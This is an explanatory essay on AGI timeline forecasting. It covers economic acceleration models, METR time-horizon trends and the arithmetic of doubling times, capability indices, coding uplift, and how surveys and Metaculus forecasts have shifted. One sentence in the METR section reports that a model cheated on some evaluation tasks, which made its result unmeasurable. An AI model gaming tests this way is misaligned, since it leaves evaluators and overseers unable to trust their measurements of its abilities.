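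Kurzweil answered that the laws of thermodynamics also describe the predictable overall result of many unpredictable events. He thought Allen and Greaves exaggerated the complexity of the brain, because its design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression. He argued that much of the brain repeats the same structures many times. This is a good reason to think that the brain's initial design is simpler than the adult brain, but a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand. The argument is also less relevant to AGI now, because developers have built today's leading AI systems by training neural networks on large amounts of data, without first working out how the brain functions.

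Judging by the figures on research productivity, Allen and Greaves were right that progress gets harder, but those figures don't show that it stops. *Draft for comment*, an online essay about the findings, argues that harder ideas alone don't imply stagnation. For decades, chipmakers made up for the difficulty by hiring more people. Bloom and colleagues even suggest that research productivity in chips fell so fast because research effort grew so fast, using up the easier ideas sooner.

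### The world economy over 12,000 years

The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from the very long run. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. They probably chose the exact day as a joke, but the curve fitted the data. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population record back a million years. In his model, a larger population has more ideas, and the technology that results feeds a still larger population. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimate for the period up to 1960 implies that each doubling of the population multiplied its growth rate by about 2.3.

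Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) did the same for world output, which he estimated at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. His model has the same feedback but adds random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. He found that when output doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46% on average.

Roodman attributes the acceleration to technology, which many people can use at once. If an economy doubles its workers, equipment and skills over a generation, its output doubles. If its technology also doubles, output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much, so if it first added one unit to each input, it next adds four. Each input, including technology, triples from two units to six, and output rises ninefold.

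Growth of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. In Roodman's model, the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years. He takes the result as a sign that growth could change sharply again, most plausibly because of AI, but doesn't believe that output will become infinite. The date depends heavily on luck. When Roodman started his simulations in 10,000 BCE, the median date was 1527.

Recent history doesn't fit this pattern well. To test his model, Roodman fitted it to the data before each date and checked how surprising the next value was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, so even a model with built-in acceleration underestimated the industrial revolution. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. In the United States, output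 per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with very little change in pace.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of his colleagues, offers a likely explanation for why growth has not sped up since about 1880. If ideas get harder to find, a population that grows exponentially can only produce exponential economic growth. Growth accelerates when higher output also leads to more people, and so to more researchers. Before the modern era it usually did, but families in most rich countries now have fewer children. Growth could therefore accelerate again if economic output could buy more researchers, as it could if AI systems did research.

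The ancient figures are weak evidence, however. Roodman's first two data points are 5,000 years apart. His figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of four million people multiplied by $400 each, the assumed cost of subsistence. Until about 1800, most people lived close to that level, so the early output figures are mostly population estimates. Some of these rest on ancient censuses, but McEvedy and Jones, who compiled a widely used set, joked that they had "not often" pulled their numbers out of the sky. The modern figures are much better, but they cover the period in which the pattern breaks down.

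It is also unclear whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few large steps. Roodman describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which history is a series of exponential periods, each with a shorter doubling time than the last. Both patterns imply that growth could speed up again. But in Hanson's model, growth is steady within each period, so two centuries of steady growth would not be evidence against another step.

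### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil also argued that major breakthroughs have come closer and closer together, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected that this pattern depends on which events one counts. People know recent history in more detail. A list with one entry for thousands of years of improvements in farming, but separate entries for the computer, the personal computer and the Web, will show acceleration regardless of how fast technology advanced.

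Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, which all showed the same trend. This makes it unlikely that he picked events to suit his argument, but it doesn't remove the bias towards recent events, because the people who made the lists would all have shared it. In 2021 Modis objected that the trend in these milestones implied about five breakthroughs as important as the transistor or the Internet in the previous twenty years, and that he could find none. He had to judge importance too, so his count is no more objective than the lists.

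Modis also argued that growth in nature follows S-curves, and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of one for an exponential. The two can be almost identical at first. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another follows an S-curve with the same initial growth and a ceiling of 1,000. After five years, the exponential is at 32 and the S-curve is at 31. After ten years, they are at 1,024 and 506. Someone with only the first five years of data, if it were slightly noisy, could not tell which curve it followed.

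Kurzweil replies with his chain of S-curves, and *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long trends in computing in the same way. Such a chain continues only if each successor arrives on time and someone pays for it. The same paper cites Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, or grows roughly a thousandfold over forty years.

In computing, new technologies have kept arriving to succeed old ones, but that is partly why people study computing so closely. Roodman contrasts computing with aeronautics. The Boeing 747 entered service and astronauts landed on the Moon about half a century ago, and progress since then has been much slower than in the half-century before. A forecaster who extended the trend in aircraft in 1970 would have made the same assumption as Kurzweil, with several decades of equally impressive data.

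AGI forecasters who extend a steady exponential have many precedents, as long as investment and research effort keep growing as they did while the trend formed. Acceleration is less common. The best examples are a century of computing and the world economy before the twentieth century, and the economy sped up while the number of people available to invent things was growing. Forecasters who expect AI progress to speed up should be able to explain where the extra research effort will come from, or why AI needs less of it than chips did.

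## How is a trend in AI capability turned into an arrival date?

Farmer and Lafond could extend trends in chips and solar modules because every product had a cost. AI capability has no such natural unit, so a forecaster must first choose what to measure. The forecaster then fits a trend to past results, decides what level counts as the milestone, calculates when the trend will reach it, and adjusts the date for whatever the measure leaves out. Two forecasters can agree on the data and still get dates years apart because they made different choices in these steps.

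### Measuring tasks in human working time

Ordinary AI tests make poor trend lines. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that AI systems soon master each new test, and that scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by rating tasks by how long they take people. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time.

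METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR hired skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they could, and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It estimated the time for tasks without a successful human attempt. By January 2026 the collection had 228 tasks. Of the 31 that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.

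Each AI attempts every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the AI's chance of completing a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is 1 ÷ 2.
- β (beta) measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

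Setting p to 80% gives an 80% time horizon of h ÷ 4^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the AI has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour task, and its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of h. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

The hours measure a task's difficulty rather than the AI's working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's first measurement. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at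 another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### METR's series and its doubling times

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the update that METR (2026) published in January with a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
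| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The individual values are imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to about twelve.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included a penalty on β, which made every curve too flat (METR, 2026). A strong model succeeds at most of the available tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The mistake had therefore exaggerated the horizons of the best models. Correcting it lowered recent values by up to 20% and reduced the figure for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

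By spring 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the models' abilities. Only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a result of 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

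In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

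To find the doubling time, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The result depends on when the data start. In the January update, horizons doubled every 196 days in data starting in 2019, every 131 days in data starting in 2023, and every 89 days in data starting in 2024, equivalent to annual growth by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17. These estimates predate the March correction, which lowered recent horizons more than early ones, so the corrected doubling times should be slightly longer.

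Comparing only the first model in the table with Opus 4.6 gives a rough check on the doubling time. Going from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours took 7.7 doublings in just under 35 months, or about four and a half months each. In April 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

A forecaster who uses only recent data gets the current pace but may mistake a temporary spurt for the trend. Farmer and Lafond's formula also implies that a short record makes long forecasts much less accurate. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the January update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason it gives is that developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and can't keep doing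 so at the same pace once it accounts for a large share of their computing budget.

The time-horizon scale may have made progress look faster in some years. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Getting from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. The trend line that starts in 2024 includes this easy stretch, so its 89-day doubling time may not hold for much longer tasks.

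For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a superexponential curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-curve because it sees no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling.

### From doubling time to date

With a constant doubling time, the arrival date follows from one formula:

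date = today + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. "Today" should be the date a model reached the present level, which may be months before the calculation.

Suppose the milestone is a 50% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, and the present level is Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in spring 2026. The milestone is 125 times the present level, or about seven doublings.

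| First year of data | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours | Extra time to reach 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.8 years | 10 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years | 7 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years | 5 months |

The dates for reaching a 2,000-hour horizon (one working year) range from about the end of 2027 to the beginning of 2030. They show how sensitive the method is and are not a forecast. The 16-hour figure is only a lower bound, and nobody knows whether an AI with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks would be AGI.

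Tripling the target from one work-year to three adds only 1.6 doublings, so it delays the date by less than a year in every row. Lengthening the doubling time from 89 to 196 days delays the date by two years, because the difference applies to all seven doublings. Uncertainty about the doubling time therefore affects the forecast more than uncertainty about which of these targets to use.

An error in the present level also matters less than an error in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans affects the results. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Raising all the horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up without changing its slope. A factor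 of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the arrival date by about five months if each doubling takes 131 days.

Forecasters must also choose a success rate. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success has the same effect as making the target about ten times longer. That adds 3.3 doublings, or 1.2 years at 131 days each. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the ratio between them wouldn't shrink much with time.

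The AI Futures Project uses the 80% horizon. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the horizon grew exponentially from 1.2 hours, the lower target would bring the date forward by about nine months at the old doubling time, and the shorter doubling time would then bring it forward by another 16. His model is superexponential, so its dates changed by different amounts.

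METR counts working time, so a month-long task takes 167 hours. Mistakenly using the 730 hours in a calendar month would add two doublings to the forecast. The original paper's trend line reached a one-month horizon in 2030. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, even the 196-day doubling time gives early 2028.

### If each doubling is shorter than the last

If progress speeds up, the doubling time shrinks during the forecast. When the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

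D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, so r is 0.9. The doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24 and so on, and infinitely many fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. The seven doublings needed to reach a work-year take 21 months, compared with 28 at a constant pace. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, the seven would take 38 months.

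If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 10% less, seven doublings take 24 months, only three months longer. But the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months instead of 40. The exact amount of acceleration therefore matters little when the target is nearby, but it may determine the arrival date for a forecaster who thinks AGI requires an extremely long horizon.

In a January note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) accepts that AGI would probably have an infinite horizon, and that growth in the horizon should therefore become superexponential at some point. But it sees little data on how quickly that will happen. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the parameter that controls the acceleration can move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

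### Adjusting for what the measure omits

METR's tasks cover a small part of what people do at work, and they are less messy than most of it. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, the tasks in its original study averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

The formula can also estimate the delay for work in which AI is behind but improving at the same speed. METR applied its method to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It found exponential trends there too, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, a forecaster who requires AGI to do this work as well should add about two years to the arrival date.

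The correction is harder when nobody has a trend for the missing skill. In one of METR's November tasks, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This suggests that research judgment is behind coding, but a forecaster can't work out from this result how many doublings behind it is.

Forecasters can also correct the date using companies' records of their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures put the 50% horizon at roughly two or three hours, although METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a model from the spring. A sixfold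 gap is 2.6 doublings, which would add about eleven months to the date at 131 days per doubling.

That calculation assumes the gap stays the same size. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend had predicted. If he is right, the forecaster needs a longer doubling time for real work, which delays the date far more than a fixed gap does. But four months is a short record, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved.

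Finally, forecasters often adjust a model's answer by judgment. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) did this in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Halstead's version of their model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, partly because the model might be missing something, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his date later, in case a shortage of training data slows progress.

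### Forecasting from a capability index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The index estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so it can compare models evaluated on different benchmarks. This lets the series continue after models have mastered any one benchmark.

Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate of the pace since late 2024 as 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Anthropic's models have sped up more on the company's own version. METR estimated that since October 2025 their scores had grown 1.9 times as fast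 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Because the score rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, the formula needs no logarithm:

date = today + (target − present score) ÷ points per year

A target 30 points above the present score would be 2.1 years away at 14 points a year and 1.8 years away at 16.4 points a year. That target is hypothetical, and the index offers no obvious way to choose a real one. Unlike a horizon of one work-year, which at least describes a kind of task, a score of 190 can't be interpreted without a separate estimate of what an AI with that score could do.

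### Coding uplift and revenue

In their August update, Lifland and colleagues gave two reasons for distrusting a threshold based on time horizons. They didn't know which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend would be, which could lead to very different dates. They therefore added two other ways of setting the threshold and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

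An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. The simple version of their method assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counted from August 2026, the milestone arrives in May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays it by only about three and a half months.

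The present uplift is a bigger source of uncertainty. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, raising the present uplift from 1.2 to 4 shortens the time to the milestone from 33 months to 13.

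Forecasters also use the staff surveys to estimate the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview, the latest model, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought progress was slower. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is unaffected, but if the exaggeration has grown, the estimate is too short.

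The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its ECI score. Revenue has so far risen about tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster guesses what that developer's annual revenue will be when it has an Automated Coder, converts the figure into a score, and estimates when models will reach it. If the guess were a hundred times present revenue, the target would be 30 points above the present score, and models gaining 15 points a year would reach it in two years.

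Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on more than capability, including profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow, so they assume revenue is now growing fivefold to sevenfold a year. If revenue grows sixfold a year, the hundredfold increase takes about 2.6 years.

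Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for each one, and the group admits its members may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. The methods also feed into the same model of how computing power and research will grow, so an error in that model would affect all three dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi reports that by November the group had moved its dates earlier, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

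## Have forecasts of AGI moved steadily earlier?

AI researchers and forecasters expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020, but their dates have not moved steadily. The biggest shift came between 2022 and 2023. On Metaculus, dates then moved later during 2025 and moved sharply earlier only in the autumn of 2026. Some apparent revisions come from new respondents or new questions rather than from anyone changing their mind.

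### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
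|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey, and Grace and colleagues cover the next two. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026, 21 months after the fieldwork, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table's dates for the fourth survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

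The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task has moved earlier in each survey, but 13 of the 19 years of change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date by which respondents saw a 10% chance moved only two years, from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey.

The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later before it moved earlier. Of 18 narrower tasks that researchers had already forecast in 2016, 15 also had later dates in the newer surveys. Even between 2022 and 2023, 11 of 32 tasks moved later, and the average task moved only one year earlier. But respondents expected AI to do most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move.

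In 2016, the forecast for occupations was 75 years later than the forecast for tasks. The gap was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Comparing the 2016 forecast for tasks with the most recent forecast for occupations would make human-level AI seem to have moved 37 years further away, although both forecasts moved earlier over that period. The gap may exist partly because respondents answered questions about particular jobs before the one about all occupations. The last of those questions asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Another possible reason is that only the question about tasks ruled out a major disruption to science. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, though the survey's instructions ruled this out.

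The shift to earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 looks like a real change of opinion. AI Impacts used the same definition in both years. It widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the others. The answer format doesn't explain the shift either. Even in the format that produces later dates, the 50% point in 2023 was 34 years away, sooner than the combined figure for 2022, which was 37 years.

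AI Impacts invites recent authors each time, though, so the surveys track opinion in a changing field rather than the views of the same people. In the first three surveys, researchers who earned their undergraduate degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who earned theirs in North America. A rise in the share of Asian-educated authors would move the average date earlier even if no one changed their mind.

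The share of invited researchers who responded fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts recruits from. If those people expect AGI sooner than other researchers do, having too few of them makes the 2042 date too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, which would bias the results in the other direction.

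The respondents also disagree so much that a single year is a poor summary. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That 55-year range is wider than any shift between two surveys.

### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus opened its easier question, on "weakly general" AI, in January 2020, and its harder one that August. The table shows the median date for each. The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the one for February 2026 from a page saved by Longterm Wiki, and the rest from Metaculus.

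| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Winter of 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
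| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

As in the surveys, the largest drop came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast for the easier question moved about 17 years earlier and the forecast for the harder one about 26. The 2020 figure is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed, because the easier question started with only about 20 forecasters, according to The Decoder. It had 747 by 2023 and about 1,800 by October 2026.

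After 2023, the dates stopped moving steadily earlier. The date for the easier milestone moved from January 2026 to August 2028 over the next three years. The date for the harder milestone reached April 2030 in the winter of 2024–25, but by February 2026 it had moved back out by three years. 80,000 Hours notes this reversal in a review that otherwise concludes every group of forecasters had shortened its estimates in recent years.

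Between July and October 2026, the forecast date for the easier question moved almost a year earlier, and the date for the harder question moved almost two years earlier. Both dates were still more than half a year later than those forecast in the winter of 2024–25, but the forecast wait had become shorter. For the harder question, it was about five years in early 2025, seven in August 2025 and four in October 2026.

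Some of the delay on the easier question may reflect the passage of time. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed a 25% chance by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If forecasters had learned only that no system had qualified over the next year, a little over a third of the original probability would have been on dates that had passed by late July 2026. Scaling the remainder back up to 100% gives a median of about mid-2029, but the actual median was August 2028. So although their date had moved 16 months later, forecasters seem to have expected faster progress than before. The calculation is rough because it estimates the curve between three known points and treats a changing crowd as one person.

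The passage of time explains less of the change in the harder question. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed a 25% chance by October 2026 and 50% by April 2030. By August, the median had moved 27 months later. By the same calculation, the passage of time explains only about a year of that shift. The rest must come from forecasters who changed their minds or from new forecasters. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to 1,741 over the same period.

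In October 2026, forecasters on the easier question gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system had already arrived by 23 September 2026. The date could be in the past because Metaculus dates arrival from the first public description of a qualifying system, even if people only establish later that it qualifies.

### Superforecasters and expert panels

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of forecasting political and other world events. One question in the tournament was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

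| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% around 2077 for the superforecasters and around 2056 for the experts. Only about 30 superforecasters and at most 15 experts answered this question. Both groups made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

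In the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel gave a median year of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The experts' median was 2050. Both groups put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, which implies about a 40% chance of AGI by each group's median year. The superforecasters' probability of AGI by mid-century has therefore roughly doubled since 2022, while the experts' has hardly changed and may have fallen slightly.

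This comparison is weak evidence about either group, because the people and the question both changed. The 2022 forecasters predicted Bostrom's opinion, while the 2026 panel predicted when most of its members would agree that AI had met the Institute's definition. If the panel's test is stricter, experts may have come to expect faster progress without giving an earlier date.

The panel provides better evidence of people changing their minds about AI's impact by 2040, because the same 264 experts and superforecasters forecast it in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most people changed their forecast by no more than one level,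 but about 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more. On average, the panel came to expect a slightly larger impact during months when Metaculus' dates for AGI moved later.

### Different people, different questions

Superforecasters' estimates depend heavily on which superforecasters are asked. In 2023 the group Samotsvety, which had followed AI much more closely than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, compared with the tournament's 1%. Some of the difference may reflect progress in between, and 80,000 Hours reports that Samotsvety's own dates had moved earlier since 2022. But Samotsvety's members were also unusually interested in AI, so treating the two figures as a shift from 1% to 28% would greatly exaggerate how much superforecasters had changed their minds.

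A small October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews could create a similar impression about researchers. It surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between about 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before the 2042 date in the latest AI Impacts survey.

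The two polls used very different definitions. Cybernews only required AGI to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it was not originally trained for. The AI Impacts question covered every task, including physical work. Researchers may well also have changed their views between December 2024 and October 2026, when AI improved quickly.

Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating an old question alongside a new one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which most respondents answered a question about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That standard is easier to meet than doing every task, so a separate panel answered a question modeled on the one from 2016, which allowed a fairer comparison with the earlier answers.

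News reports can suggest a revision just by quoting different people. 80,000 Hours compares the years by which several groups gave AGI a 25% chance. The year was 2026 for AI company leaders in January 2025, about 2032 for the researchers surveyed in 2023, and 2047 for the superforecasters of 2022. If a newspaper quoted the superforecasters first and the company leaders later, the date would appear to move 21 years earlier, even if neither group had revised its forecast.

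Headline writers also tend to choose the earlier of two dates. The Decoder put Metaculus' January 2026 date in its headline and gave the harder question's date, October 2031, only in the article. VentureBeat's headline on the 2023 survey announced a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks in 20 years, although respondents put the automation of all occupations in 2116.

Delays in academic publishing can also make old forecasts look new. In October 2025, PYMNTS reported the 2047 date as the result of a survey released that month, because the journal paper had just appeared, but the respondents had answered two years earlier. By then, AI Impacts had already collected the answers behind the 2042 date, but it did not publish them for almost another year.

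## Why did particular forecasters change their dates?

Surveys usually record when a group's dates moved but not why. A few forecasters have published their reasons along with their dates, some over many years. Readers can use these records to estimate how much of a revision came from events in AI and how much from a change in the forecaster's method or judgment.

### Dates based on the brain's computing power

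Early forecasters often estimated the computing power of the human brain and asked when computers would match it. AI Futures Project lists three who did this and whether their dates changed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. In 1999 he moved to 2040, thirty years after his supercomputer date but only ten years after his personal computer date. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

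The passage of time alone pushes a median later, so a forecaster who keeps the same median for 25 years has in effect revised the forecast. In 2001, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 27 years. He now gives it the same chance of arriving within little more than two, so he must have become much more confident that it will come soon. Kurzweil's date comes largely from his curve for computing power, and he has little reason to change it while computing follows the curve. His consistency is therefore weak evidence that he has taken account of everything researchers have learned about AI since 1999.

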